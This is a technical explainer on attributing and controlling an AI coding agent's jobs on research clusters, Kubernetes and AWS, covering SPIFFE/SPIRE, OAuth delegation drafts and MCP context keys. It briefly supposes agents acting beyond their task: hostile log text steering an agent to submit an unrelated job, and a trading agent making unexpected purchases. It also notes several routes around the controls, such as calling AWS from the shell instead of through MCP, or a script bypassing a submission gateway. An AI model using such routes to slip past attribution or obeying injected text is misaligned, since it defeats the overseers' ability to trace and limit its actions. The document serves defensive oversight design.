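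Certificate authorities began to issue robot certificates for automated clients. The name on each certificate included the word "Robot", a description of the program and a responsible person or group, so a site could see that a request was automated and knew whom to contact. But when a portal ran jobs for many people under one robot certificate, the site needed the portal's records to find out who had asked for each job.

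Pilot jobs had the same difficulty. A pilot is a placeholder that waits in a site's queue and, once it has a machine, fetches real work from a central list. One pilot could run work for many researchers under a single credential. Sites wanted to control who used their machines, but they couldn't tell whose work a pilot was running. The researchers' programs could also interfere with the pilot or with one another, because they all ran under the same local account.

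glexec was a tool that let a pilot switch identity before it started someone's work. Nikhef's *gLExec* explains that the program maps a grid identity to a Unix account and can change the UID and groups of a running process accordingly. *glideinWMS experience with glexec* reports that OSG and EGI, large grids in the United States and Europe, deployed it because checking only the pilot's credential did not properly deal with the final user's identity. OSG sites then used it for several years.

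A version for agents would let Maria's harness start `sbatch` as `maria-agent`. It would have some of glexec's drawbacks. According to OSG's *Using gLExec to improve security* (2008), sites had to install glexec on every machine that ran jobs, and pilots needed to support it. Sites could require it by policy but couldn't force a pilot to call it. OSG argued that the people running pilots had a good reason to use it, since separate UIDs protected the pilots from malicious users. Maria has a similar reason, since a separate account would protect her files from her agent's mistakes.

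Containers later replaced glexec. Mambelli's *Using Apptainer in a pilot-based distributed workload manager* describes pilots that now start researchers' work inside Apptainer containers. The change probably happened in large part because containers are easier to run. They keep each person's work separate without a local account for each person or a privileged program that switches between accounts.

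A container doesn't identify whose work is inside it, so the site has to get that from the pilot system's records. Similarly, if a computing centre confined agents to containers, their mistakes would do less damage, but the centre would still need a gateway's log, or something like it, to attribute their jobs.

### Drafts on delegation to agents

Token exchange is an established standard, but the proposals described here for applying it to AI agents are still Internet-Drafts. Individuals submitted them to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, and each draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it.

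An `act` claim need not specify the actor's type. The actor could be an administrator helping Maria or an agent, so a gateway would need its own list of agents' names. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors and classify them by type. This is probably the most relevant of the proposals for a centre that wants to distinguish software from people.

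Other drafts deal with long chains of delegation. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Krishnan and Parecki (2026) object that `act` records who the actors were but not what limits applied at each step. They also point out that the login service builds the chain by itself, without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that passed on its authority. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note that different systems have no common rules for preserving and checking a chain, and propose six sets of rules that vary partly in how much of the chain to disclose. These questions matter more when agents delegate to one another across organisations than when Maria uses one agent on one cluster.

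User consent is less settled than it looked in 2025. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that a request for permission should name the specific agent, so that the user would know which one they were approving. The draft expired on 26 February 2026, and the IETF lists it as no longer active. Kumar's August 2026 draft also covers user consent. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) does too, and combines evidence of consent with delegation across several agents. Even if one of these became a standard, somebody would still have to write the code that carries the agent's name into Slurm's records.

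### NIST's work on agent identity

*Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of its identity specialists, argues against the arrangement that Maria's agent uses. They write that running an agent under a local user account lets it impersonate the user and act with broad access, which undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action even if that person denies it. They want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them.

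The post is advice, and the project behind it is at an early stage. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked for comments on a possible demonstration by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The project's aims include letting access systems distinguish agents from people, linking agents to specific users, and logging actions under the agent's identity. The planned result is a practice guide with working examples. The project would begin with agents inside organisations, where operators have more control, and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. That scope suits a university cluster reasonably well, except perhaps for agents on students' laptops.

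The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for Galluzzo's talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In a separate NIST consultation on securing agents, Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others asked for agents to have distinct identities, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some of these companies sell identity or security products, so their support is weaker evidence of need than the problems computing centres describe.

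NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received, but the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"), still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November 2026 describes the demonstration as planned. The standards Booth and colleagues are considering for the demonstration include OAuth, for delegating a user's rights, and SPIFFE, for identifying the software that uses those rights.

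## What does a SPIFFE identity prove about an agent?

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard that gives running software its own identity. A program with a SPIFFE identity can prove to another program what it is without storing a password or key. Companies mostly use SPIFFE for services, such as a web server that calls a database. Maria's harness could use it in a token exchange, where the harness has to prove that it is `maria-tuner`. What the identity proves depends on the facts a cluster checks before issuing it.

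### Trust domains, IDs and SVIDs

A SPIFFE identity belongs to a workload, which SPIFFE defines as a single piece of software "deployed with a particular configuration for a single purpose" (reproduced in API Evangelist's *SPIFFE Concepts*). A workload may have several running copies, as long as they all perform the same task.

Each workload belongs to a trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same signing authority. Maria's whole cluster could be one trust domain. The workload's SPIFFE ID is a name that begins with the domain, such as `spiffe://cluster.example.edu/agent/maria-tuner`.

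Anyone can write down that name, so the workload also needs an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), a short-lived document that the domain's authority has signed. According to the SPIFFE project, an SVID contains one SPIFFE ID, which represents the service presenting the SVID. The document is usually either an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, or a JSON Web Token. A program that presents a certificate must also prove that it holds the matching private key. Someone who copies a token in transit can use it to impersonate the workload, so the project recommends certificates where possible.

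The recipient checks the signature against the domain's trust bundle, a set of public keys that changes as the authority replaces old keys.

A workload gets its SVID through the Workload API, typically a socket that only processes on the same machine can reach. SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* specifies that the caller presents no password or token to this API. The software behind the socket can instead inspect what the operating system reports about the calling process, so a program doesn't need one secret to obtain another.

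### How SPIRE issues an SVID

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, has a central server that signs SVIDs and a background service on each machine that hands them out. The SPIRE project calls this service a "SPIRE agent", but it has nothing to do with AI agents, so "SPIRE daemon" is a clearer name.

Before issuing an SVID, SPIRE performs attestation, which means checking facts about a machine or process before trusting it. Kanoon, in *Everyone wants SPIFFE. Can You Afford to Build SPIRE Right?*, divides the process into four steps. On Maria's login node, they would be:

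1. The SPIRE daemon proves to the server which machine it is running on. The server then gives the daemon an SVID of its own.
2. The server sends the daemon the registration entries for that machine. Each entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with the facts that a process must match to receive it. The daemon requests the SVIDs in advance and caches them.
3. A process connects to the daemon's socket. The daemon gets the caller's process ID from the kernel and uses it to collect selectors, which are labelled facts such as `unix:uid:20417`.
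4. The daemon compares the selectors with its entries. If the process has every selector in an entry, the daemon returns that entry's SVID and the trust bundle.

An entry for Maria's agent, adapted from an example by the SPIFFE project, might be:

```
parentID: spiffe://cluster.example.edu/node/login1
spiffeID: spiffe://cluster.example.edu/agent/maria-tuner
selectors:
- unix:uid:20417
```

The first step matters because the facts about a process come from the machine's own kernel, and anyone who controls the machine could falsify them. Kanoon points out that a cloud machine can present a signed document from its provider, while a server in a university's machine room can't. The university server can instead use a TPM, a security chip that protects keys. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* also lists methods that use an existing SSH or X.509 certificate, or a token generated by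 the SPIRE server.

### Which selectors match Maria's agent?

The example entry doesn't single out the agent, because Maria's shell and her harness both have UID 20417. The daemon would give either of them an SVID for `maria-tuner`. The signature would be valid, but the certificate would prove no more about the agent than MUNGE does.

SPIRE can also check which program is calling. According to a copy of SPIRE's documentation on CNCFStack, an administrator can turn on two more selectors: the path of the program's file and the file's SHA-256 hash, which changes if the file changes. The hash identifies a release of a product, and combined with Maria's UID, it identifies that release running under her account.

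This works if the harness is a single compiled program, but not if Python or another shared interpreter runs it. Developers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, ran into this problem when using SPIRE to protect encrypted jobs on LUMI. According to their project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *HPCS High Performance Computing Secured*, SPIRE used the hash of `python3`, not their script. An entry for that hash would match every Python program Maria runs, including her training code. The developers suggest compiling the script where possible, so that it has its own hash.

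A harness may also lack code for calling the Workload API. It could run SPIRE's command-line tool to fetch the SVID, but then the tool is the caller, so the hash is the tool's. Maria could run the same tool by hand and match the same selectors. Kanoon describes another common workaround, a helper program that fetches an SVID and saves it to disk for software that can't fetch its own. If the helper saved the file under Maria's account, her other programs could probably read it.

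Each new release of the harness has a new hash, so the centre would have to add that hash before the updated harness could get an SVID. A malicious user on a shared login node could also slow the daemon by making it hash very large files. A path stays the same between releases, but if the harness is installed in Maria's home directory, any of her processes can put a different program there.

The larger problem is that Maria and her agent both run `/usr/bin/sbatch`, and the daemon examines the process that calls its socket, not that process's ancestors. The table assumes a compiled harness and a small wrapper that requests an SVID whenever someone runs `sbatch`, since `sbatch` doesn't request one itself.

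| Selector in the entry | The harness | Wrapper, when the agent submits | Wrapper, when Maria submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's user ID | Match | Match | Match |
| Path or hash of the harness | Match | No match | No match |
| An extra group that the centre gives the harness | Match | Match | No match |
| A systemd service that contains the harness | Match | Match | No match |

The last two rows use attributes that child processes inherit. A privileged launcher could start the harness with an additional Unix group, such as `ai-agents`, which Linux would pass on to every command the agent ran. Or the centre could run the harness as its own service under systemd, which manages background services on most Linux machines. SPIRE has selectors for both. Neither selector depends on the interpreter or the release, so they seem more practical than a hash, but the centre has to control how the harness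 starts.

SPIRE also accepts custom plugins, so a site could write one that follows the caller's parent IDs and reports whether a known harness is among its ancestors. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' monitor, the plugin wouldn't have to catch `sbatch` by sampling, because the wrapper would still be running while it waited for its SVID. The plugin would still have the other weaknesses of an ancestry check, such as missing a command the agent runs through tmux.

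### An agent in its own container

SPIRE's selectors work better when the agent runs in its own container. The container then holds the harness, the shell it opens and the programs it starts, while Maria's own shell stays outside. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, SPIRE can check the caller's namespace and service account, an identity that Kubernetes assigns to software. With Docker, it can check the container's labels and image. The harness and everything it starts in the container would match the same entry, whichever interpreter they use.

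Companies already consider a similar design for automated software builds, which somewhat resemble cluster jobs. A build runs for a few minutes and often needs permission to publish or deploy software. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) describes giving each build a SPIFFE identity when it starts, based on facts such as its container's metadata. This identity replaces stored secrets, which an attacker could steal and use after the build ends. An agent's session could get an identity in the same way.

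But the match shows only that a process is running inside the container. If Maria opens a shell there to repair a file, she can get the agent's SVID. The image ID also describes only the software the container started with. If the agent later downloads a package or writes a new program, processes that run the new code will still match. The LUMI project's developers warn that a Docker image ID can be spoofed in their set-up.

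Many research clusters use Apptainer, which normally runs a container under the UID of the user who starts it. SPIRE's built-in selectors cover Docker, Kubernetes, systemd, Unix processes and Slurm jobs, but not Apptainer containers. If Maria started her agent in an Apptainer container, the basic Unix check would again return UID 20417, so the centre would need an extra group, a systemd service or its own plugin to tell the agent from Maria.

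### Can Slurm use an SVID?

Slurm can't use an SVID directly. Its MUNGE plugin and its own authentication plugin don't read X.509 certificates from users, and its token plugin expects a Unix user name. A token SVID has the SPIFFE ID in its `sub` claim, according to Teleport's *Introduction to SPIFFE*. If a site told Slurm to read the user name from `sub`, Slurm would look for a user called `spiffe://cluster.example.edu/agent/maria-tuner`, which isn't a valid Unix name.

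SchedMD says Slurm can verify tokens with RS256 signatures, which use RSA keys, so SPIRE would also have to sign with RSA. Slurm reads the trusted keys from a file, which the centre would have to update whenever SPIRE replaced its keys. Whoever controls a key in that file can sign a token for any user, so the centre would have to trust the SPIRE server as much as a login service whose tokens Slurm accepts directly.

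Smaller differences in token format can also cause failures. In *Secure Workload Identity with SPIRE and OIDC*, Kanoon describes a SPIRE-based platform that the job-search company Indeed built to access outside services such as AWS. Kanoon reports that AWS rejected some of Indeed's tokens because a SPIRE plugin wrote the creation and expiry times as decimal numbers. Slurm also requires both times, so a centre would have to test that Slurm accepts its tokens.

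The SKA Observatory (SKAO), which is building two large radio telescopes, already has a service that submits Slurm jobs with a software identity as the user name. SKAO's *Changelog* records a switch to signed tokens in which the client ID, the name of the program making the request, becomes the user name. This avoids the problem with long SPIFFE IDs, but if Maria's agent used such a token, the agent's name would replace hers in the User field.

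A submission gateway is a better fit. The harness could use its SVID to prove the agent's identity in the token exchange, and the gateway could put the SPIFFE ID in the job's AdminComment.

SPIRE can also issue an identity to a job that is already running. Its reference lists a built-in Slurm plugin that provides selectors "based on Slurm job information", so a process in job 48213 could call the SPIRE daemon on gpu07 and get an SVID if the job matched a registration entry. But Slurm's information about the job contains only what arrived at submission. If Slurm recorded the job as Maria's, SPIRE has no other information to identify her agent.

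A SPIFFE identity could help identify the follow-up job's parent, though. If the selectors include the job number and `tune.sh` submits `final.sh` through a gateway that checks SVIDs, the gateway could record job 48213 as the parent. The SVID would be better evidence than an environment variable, which the script can change. The centre would have to create an entry for each job after Slurm assigned its number, and `tune.sh` could still bypass the gateway by calling `sbatch` directly.

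### SPIRE on supercomputers

Some supercomputers already run SPIRE as part of their management software. HPE says in *SPIFFE/SPIRE graduates, enabling greater security solutions* (2022) that SPIRE is an integral part of Cray System Management, which administrators use to run its large Cray machines and their thousands of compute nodes. LUMI and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre were among the sites that used it in production. HPE, which sells these machines, doesn't describe giving identities to users' jobs. A centre with this software may have staff who know SPIRE, but it would still need entries and policies for agents.

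The LUMI encryption project is closer to what an agent would need, because it gives identities to users' own workloads. Its developers wanted to let researchers choose which users and nodes could decrypt their data. They also wanted the system to work without changes by LUMI's administrators, which limited what SPIRE could prove. LUMI provided no TPMs at the time, so the project used a placeholder service that gave a join token to anyone who asked, and a daemon could join the trust domain without proving which machine it ran on.

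The developers, who described the project in March 2024 as still under development, had considered using Slurm to identify nodes but hadn't done so, because they first needed to establish that it was a trustworthy source. They suggest that administrators, rather than users, could attest the nodes. That would be essential if a centre wanted to use SVIDs as evidence after an incident, because otherwise a user could run a daemon on a machine they control and have it report false information.

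### When every copy of an agent has the same identity

Kubernetes deployments often give many agents a single SPIFFE ID. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post by the software company Solo.io, explains that Istio, a widely used system for securing connections between services, derives the SPIFFE ID from the service account. Four copies of a service running under one account therefore all get the same ID.

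The post gives the example of a bank with four copies of a trading agent. At 3 a.m., one starts buying cryptocurrency. The trades are within its permissions. The other three copies run the same code but behave differently because they have built up different context. An auditor who sees only the shared ID can't tell which copy made the trades, so Solo.io argues that each copy needs its own identity.

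A shared ID matters much less for ordinary web servers, because any copy should handle the same request the same way. The objection is reasonable for agents, but it is mainly about attribution, since all four copies may need identical permissions. Even then, an investigator might be able to tell from other logs which container opened a connection. The consequences could be worse on a research cluster if the centre ran every researcher's agent under one service account, because nobody could tell from the SVID even whether the agent was Maria's or a colleague's.

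This problem comes from how administrators assign IDs, not from the standard. Under the standard, several copies count as one workload only if they perform the same task, and two agents with different prompts arguably don't. Solo.io itself says SPIFFE can support separate IDs and suggests adding an instance number to the end of each. HashiCorp's *Better together* describes how SPIRE can base the ID on the pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes starts together. New agents then get their own identities automatically and can be traced in audit logs. HashiCorp sells Vault, which accepts these identities.

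An ID for each pod distinguishes agents only as far as the centre runs them in separate pods. If Maria runs three sessions in one pod, all three can get the same SVID. The centre could tell them apart by giving each session its own pod.

Finer identities also require more administration. SPIRE issues an SVID only if there is a matching entry. The 18,000 monthly sessions in the earlier example come to about 900 entries each working day, and something has to create each one and remove it afterwards. By default, the daemon checks for new entries every five seconds, so an agent may have to wait briefly for its SVID. On Kubernetes, a separate program can manage the entries automatically, but Kanoon warns that workloads fail to get identities if the program falls out of sync with the running software.

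SPIRE takes effort to run. Kanoon says it needs a replicated server, a shared database, protected signing keys, monitoring and a daemon on every machine. He cites an estimate from Defakto, which sells a commercial SPIFFE product, that small deployments typically take 6 to 12 months and complex ones 12 to 24. Kanoon works for Aembit, which sells a rival to SPIRE, so both companies benefit if SPIRE looks difficult. Even so, a centre that only wants to label agents' jobs should compare this work with creating a separate Unix account for each agent, which is much simpler.

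Solo.io also asks how anyone could write access rules for so many changing IDs. One answer is a rule for every ID that begins with the same path. A cluster could give all of Maria's agents the same permissions through the prefix `/agent/maria/` and use the rest of the ID only to tell sessions apart in its logs.

### Red Hat's two layers of identity

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that uses SPIFFE for services and a delegation token for the user and agent. A user called Alice wants an agent, `summarizer-tech`, to summarise a document. The request reaches a program called the agent service, which then contacts the document service:

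1. Alice logs in and gets a token that names her.
2. Her request goes to the agent service. A proxy beside that service intercepts the request and exchanges Alice's token for one that names both Alice and `summarizer-tech`.
3. The agent service connects to the document service. Each proves its identity to the other with a SPIFFE certificate that is valid for an hour.
4. The document service checks the new token, and a separate policy engine decides whether both Alice and the agent have permission to read the document.

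Red Hat checks the certificate and the token independently. A compromised service can't forge a token for another user, and a thief who has only a token can't open the connection. The agent service's code doesn't perform the token exchange, so a model can't skip it. In that respect, the token is more reliable than a comment that an agent adds to its own jobs.

The certificate in this demonstration identifies the agent service, which can handle requests for many agents. The name `summarizer-tech` appears only in the token. Red Hat says Kagenti, the open-source project that manages the agents, can give an agent its own SPIFFE identity when the deployment allows it. Users don't get SPIFFE certificates, because SPIRE is designed for long-running software that administrators register at deployment, whereas people log in and out.

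For Maria, this design would combine the SVID, which could show that the request came from the container where her harness runs, with the token, which could show that the login service accepted `maria-tuner` as acting for her.

A cluster that copied Red Hat's example token would need to change it, because the token puts the agent in `sub` and Alice in `act`. The token-exchange standard uses these fields the other way around, so under the standard the token means that Alice is acting for the agent. If two services read the token differently, one could record the wrong party as responsible.

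Red Hat acknowledges another gap, which it calls the "last mile" problem. Each storage system or outside service authenticates users in its own way, so something has to translate the delegation token for each one. Slurm would need this translation too.

Red Hat and Solo.io both have a commercial interest in this subject. Solo.io sells software for managing connections between services, and Red Hat's *Chapter 12. Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* documents a SPIRE-based component of OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product. Red Hat labels the technology in its blog post as under development and doesn't promise to support it. The post shows that the parts can work together but reports no measurements of how reliably they attribute agents' actions.

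### Workload identity at the IETF

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group covers the parts of workload identity that SPIFFE leaves open. Its drafts describe an overall architecture, the exchange of credentials between systems and a new Workload Identity Token. *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, from Teleport, which sells identity products, dates the group's charter to March 2024.

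The new token is tied to a cryptographic key, and the software presenting it has to prove that it holds that key, so a copied token is useless by itself. SPIRE can already issue a version of this token, but the feature is experimental and off by default.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues applies WIMSE's architecture to AI agents. It treats an agent as a workload, so the agent could use a SPIFFE ID as its identifier and OAuth to get a user's permission. This is close to Red Hat's design. Adopting the draft wouldn't change what SPIRE can check on Maria's login node, where poorly chosen selectors would still give her and her agent the same ID.

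### The person, the model and the purpose

CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* says that SPIFFE verifies the infrastructure a workload runs on and how the workload was placed there. With good node checks and selectors, an SVID is therefore strong evidence that the caller was, say, a process in a particular container on an approved machine.

A SPIFFE identity doesn't prove who asked the agent to run a job. An SVID has one SPIFFE ID and no standard field for a user. An ID such as `/agent/maria-tuner` contains Maria's name only because an administrator put it there. If a colleague sent prompts to the same agent, the resulting jobs would carry the same ID as Maria's.

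The SVID doesn't identify the model either. Maria's harness may send its prompts to a model in a company's data centre, which the cluster's SPIRE daemon can't examine. Many harnesses let a user switch models with a setting, which doesn't change the program's hash or container. If the cluster ran the model itself, as HPCAgent-Bench does inside its Slurm jobs, the model server could have its own SVID. The harness could then verify which server it was using, but the usual selectors wouldn't show which model that server had loaded.

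An agent's purpose can change while its identity stays the same. Maria might ask an agent to find a better learning rate in the morning, then ask it to delete old checkpoints in the same session that afternoon. If hostile text in a log then led the agent to submit an unrelated job, its process would still match the registration entry. SPIRE would still renew the agent's X.509 certificate, as it normally does halfway through the certificate's life.

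## How do Kubernetes and cloud access systems mark an agent's actions?

Much AI work runs on Kubernetes or on a cloud platform, where logs can record more than one identity for a request. A Kubernetes log entry can contain both the identity that sent a request and the one it was acting for. AWS marks requests that arrive through its own services for agents, and Microsoft and Google issue identities meant for agents. These methods work only if the agent uses the right credential or route.

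### Maria's job on Kubernetes

Suppose Maria's lab also has a Kubernetes cluster. People and programs start jobs there by sending requests to the API server, the program that handles every change to the cluster. Maria sends hers with `kubectl`, a command that reads the server's address and her credentials from a file called a kubeconfig. If her agent runs `kubectl create -f tune.yaml` in her session, `kubectl` reads the same file.

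The API server can write an audit event for each request, but only if an administrator has given it a policy that specifies what to log. With invented values, the main fields for the agent's request would be:

```
"verb": "create",
"objectRef": { "resource": "jobs", "namespace": "vision-lab", "name": "tune" },
"user": { "username": "maria", "groups": ["vision-lab"] },
"sourceIPs": ["10.0.4.11"],
"userAgent": "kubectl/v1.35.1 (linux/amd64)"
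```

The server gets the username by checking Maria's credential. Like the UID that MUNGE checks, the username doesn't show whether she or her agent sent the request.

The `userAgent` field names the program that made the request, but the client writes this text itself and the server doesn't check it. An agent that runs `kubectl` sends the same text as Maria does when she runs it, and any program can send a false name. The server takes the last address from the connection itself, but a client can invent the earlier ones by adding a header to its request.

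The job object that Kubernetes stores has no field for the user who created it, so a centre that doesn't keep audit events can't look up the creator later.

### A service account for the agent

The centre could instead run the agent in its own pod under a service account called `maria-tuner`. The agent could then submit jobs as itself, or it could openly impersonate Maria. The audit events would differ as follows:

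| Field | Agent uses Maria's kubeconfig | Agent uses its service account | Agent's account impersonates Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user.username` | maria | system:serviceaccount:vision-lab:maria-tuner | system:serviceaccount:vision-lab:maria-tuner |
| `impersonatedUser.username` | (absent) | (absent) | maria |
| Pod name, in `user.extra` | (absent) | The agent's pod | The agent's pod |
| `userAgent` | Whatever the client sends | Whatever the client sends | Whatever the client sends |

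The pod name comes from the service account token that Kubernetes gives each pod. Kubernetes binds the token to that pod, so the API server rejects it once the pod is gone. Recent versions also record the token's ID and the machine the pod was assigned to. If each of Maria's sessions has its own pod, readers of the audit log can therefore tell the sessions apart without SPIRE.

About once an hour, Kubernetes replaces the tokens it puts in pods. By default, the API server still accepts an old token for up to a year, as long as the pod exists, so that older programs that read the token only once don't fail.

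The pod name identifies the pod Kubernetes sent the token to, even if the request came from somewhere else. If Maria copied the token to her laptop and used it there, the event would still name the agent's pod, though the last source address might show that the request came from her laptop. She could also request a new token with `kubectl create token maria-tuner`, if she has permission. By default, that token isn't tied to a pod, and the audit event for her request can include the token's ID. An investigator could match that ID to later events and find that Maria had obtained the credential herself.

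### Impersonation with both names

In the last column of the table, the agent authenticates as `maria-tuner` and adds a header that names Maria. The API server checks whether `maria-tuner` may impersonate her, then uses Maria's permissions to decide whether to allow the request. The audit event records both names. Kubernetes calls this impersonation, but it is closer to what the token-exchange standard calls delegation.

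The agent could instead use Maria's kubeconfig to authenticate as her and impersonate `maria-tuner`, which would limit the request to the agent's permissions. The event would then have her name in `user` and the agent's in `impersonatedUser`. A centre has to choose one arrangement and tell its investigators which, or they may confuse Maria's actions with the agent's. Having the agent authenticate as itself and impersonate Maria is safer, because an agent that holds her kubeconfig can leave out the impersonation header.

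The traditional permission to impersonate Maria lets the agent do anything she can do. Kubernetes 1.35, released in December 2025, introduced a narrower alternative called constrained impersonation. With it, the agent's account needs one permission to impersonate Maria and another for each kind of action it may take while doing so. A centre could let `maria-tuner` create jobs as Maria but not read her secrets. The feature was released as an alpha, which administrators have to turn on, and it doesn't restrict an account that still has the older permission.

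### The follow-up job on Kubernetes

When the tuning job's pod tries to create the final training job, it normally authenticates with its own service account rather than inheriting Maria's login as a Slurm job does. That account usually can't create jobs until an administrator gives it permission. If it has permission, the audit event for the final job records the name of the pod that requested it, so an investigator can trace the final job to the tuning job. The pod name is better evidence than the environment variable available under Slurm because the server takes the name from a signed token.

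Tracing a pod to Maria's agent takes an extra step because the agent creates a job object and a Kubernetes controller then creates the pod. The pod's audit event names the controller, so the investigator has to follow the pod's owner reference back to the job. If the pod contains a copy of Maria's kubeconfig, the investigator can't trace its requests this way, because they would arrive under her name without identifying the pod.

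### A request through AWS

AWS logs requests to its services in CloudTrail and uses IAM, its identity and access management system, to decide whether to allow them. A person or program often works by temporarily taking on an IAM role, an identity with its own set of permissions.

An agent can reach AWS through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside tools. AWS runs several managed MCP servers, which expose its services as tools. The most general, the AWS MCP Server, gives an agent access to more than 15,000 AWS operations, according to AWS.

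AWS's managed MCP servers add two labels, called context keys, to every request they pass on. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any managed MCP server, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains that server's name. AWS says callers can't fake these keys because it adds them inside its own service.

Suppose Maria's agent uses this route to submit the tuning job to AWS Batch, which queues jobs much as Slurm does:

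1. The harness asks the AWS MCP Server to run a command. The request carries Maria's AWS credentials.
2. The server adds the two keys and forwards the request to Batch under Maria's identity.
3. Batch checks whether her role may submit jobs, including any rules that mention the keys.
4. CloudTrail records the tool request and the job submission, if the centre has turned on the right logging.

AWS's sample log entry is for reading a file. If a job submission follows the same pattern, its main fields would be:

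```
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/maria",
  "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
},
"eventSource": "batch.amazonaws.com",
"eventName": "SubmitJob",
"sourceIPAddress": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com",
"userAgent": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
```

The principal is still Maria's role, and `invokedBy` names the MCP server. No field in the entry names Claude Code, Codex or any other harness.

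In AWS's example, the entry for the tool request also includes an exact copy of the parameters the agent sent, a session ID and how long the tool took to run. It doesn't include Maria's prompt, which would still have to come from the harness's transcript.

A new CloudTrail trail normally logs management events, but customers have to turn on logging for data events and pay extra for it. AWS classifies the calls that its MCP servers forward as data events. A centre with the default settings could therefore have a record of the jobs Maria submits by hand but none of the jobs her agent submits through MCP.

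### A rule that blocks the marked route

A centre can use the keys to restrict what an agent does without restricting Maria. Adapted from AWS's examples, this rule stops anyone from submitting a Batch job through a managed MCP server:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "batch:SubmitJob",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

Maria could still run the same operation from her own terminal, because that request wouldn't have the key.

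A small change to such a rule can make it block people as well as agents. The post in which AWS introduced the keys has an example meant to stop agents from reaching AWS's hosted Kubernetes service through the wrong MCP server. The example denies any request in which `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is not equal to the right server's name. But IAM treats a "not equal" test as true when the key is missing, so the rule would also block people who use the service directly. AWS's longer guide to agent access avoids this by applying the denial only when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is also true.

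AWS customers could once keep agents out with rules that denied the action `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`. AWS now says that such rules have no effect and that customers should use the context keys instead.

### The keys mark a route

The keys record the route a request took, although AWS presents them as a way to tell AI-driven actions from human ones. Coding agents usually have a shell, so Maria's agent could run `aws batch submit-job` with her credentials instead of calling the MCP server. That request would have neither key, and the rule above wouldn't stop it. AWS acknowledges that the controls apply to one of the agent's two paths to the same operation.

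The company suggests removing shell access from agents that use AWS only through MCP. That may suit an agent that answers billing questions, but it probably would not suit Maria's, which needs a shell to edit and test her code.

The keys can also appear on requests that don't come from an agent. An ordinary script could call a managed MCP server with Maria's credentials, and its requests would have the same keys as an agent's. This is probably rare today, because a programmer who knows which operation to run has little reason to go through MCP.

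A newer AWS sign-in method records a bit more about the client. Maria can authorise an agent in her browser through OAuth, and AWS issues it tokens that last up to an hour. The agent gets no permissions that she lacks, and her role remains the principal in the log. But AWS also records IDs for the OAuth client and the sign-in session, and later requests can be matched to that session. A centre could deny all requests from one session, which would stop an agent that uses those tokens while Maria kept working through another session.

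### When one request starts another

The developer Pico, in *AWS marked the agent traffic*, argues that an agent can lose the mark in one step. Suppose a rule forbids deleting files through MCP. The agent uses MCP to call a function on Lambda, the AWS service that runs short programs on demand, and the function deletes a file. The call to the function has the mark, but the deletion doesn't, so the rule doesn't apply.

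AWS's documentation supports this for Lambda. AWS defines the MCP keys as present when an MCP server uses the caller's credentials to make a request. A Lambda function uses the credentials of its own role, so the deletion is a new request from a different principal. A Batch job with its own role would behave the same way. If Maria's tuning job submitted the final training job from inside AWS, CloudTrail would record the tuning job's role, without her name or the MCP mark.

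The mark may survive when one service calls another, because some AWS services act for the caller through forward access sessions. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) gives the example of a storage service that has to decrypt a file. It passes the caller's identity and session attributes to the encryption service, which checks that same person's permissions. Related keys, such as `aws:CalledVia`, then list the services along the way. Neither that page nor the definitions of the MCP keys settles whether the MCP mark survives a second forwarded call, so a centre that relied on the mark would have to test the services it uses.

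Pico suggests putting a matching rule on the function's role. This is sensible if only agents use the function, but if people use it too, the rule would also block them, because by then the request carries nothing that distinguishes them from agents. Pico's post promotes AgentLair, a product that issues its own tokens to agents and logs their actions. Pico also criticizes CloudTrail for not grouping an agent's calls into a session, but AWS's sample entry includes a session ID.

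### Tags and roles of one's own

Many people run MCP servers themselves, using either servers that AWS publishes or ones they wrote. AWS adds no keys to requests from these servers, so the server has to assume an IAM role and attach session tags, such as `AccessType=AI`. IAM rules can then check for the tag.

The tags are easy to miss in the log. They appear in the CloudTrail entry for when the server takes on the role, and an investigator has to use the session name to connect that entry to later requests. The tags are also only as trustworthy as the server's code. If the server runs on Maria's laptop under her login, her other programs, including the agent, may be able to change that code.

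AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends giving each type of agent its own role, with a name such as `agent-role-maria-tuner`. It advises searching the logs by role name first and then by tag, because many entries don't include the tags.

| How the request reaches AWS | Principal in CloudTrail | Sign of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Managed MCP server | Maria's role | The MCP server's name |
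| Command line with Maria's credentials | Maria's role | None |
| Self-managed server with session tags | The server's role | The tags, in an earlier entry |
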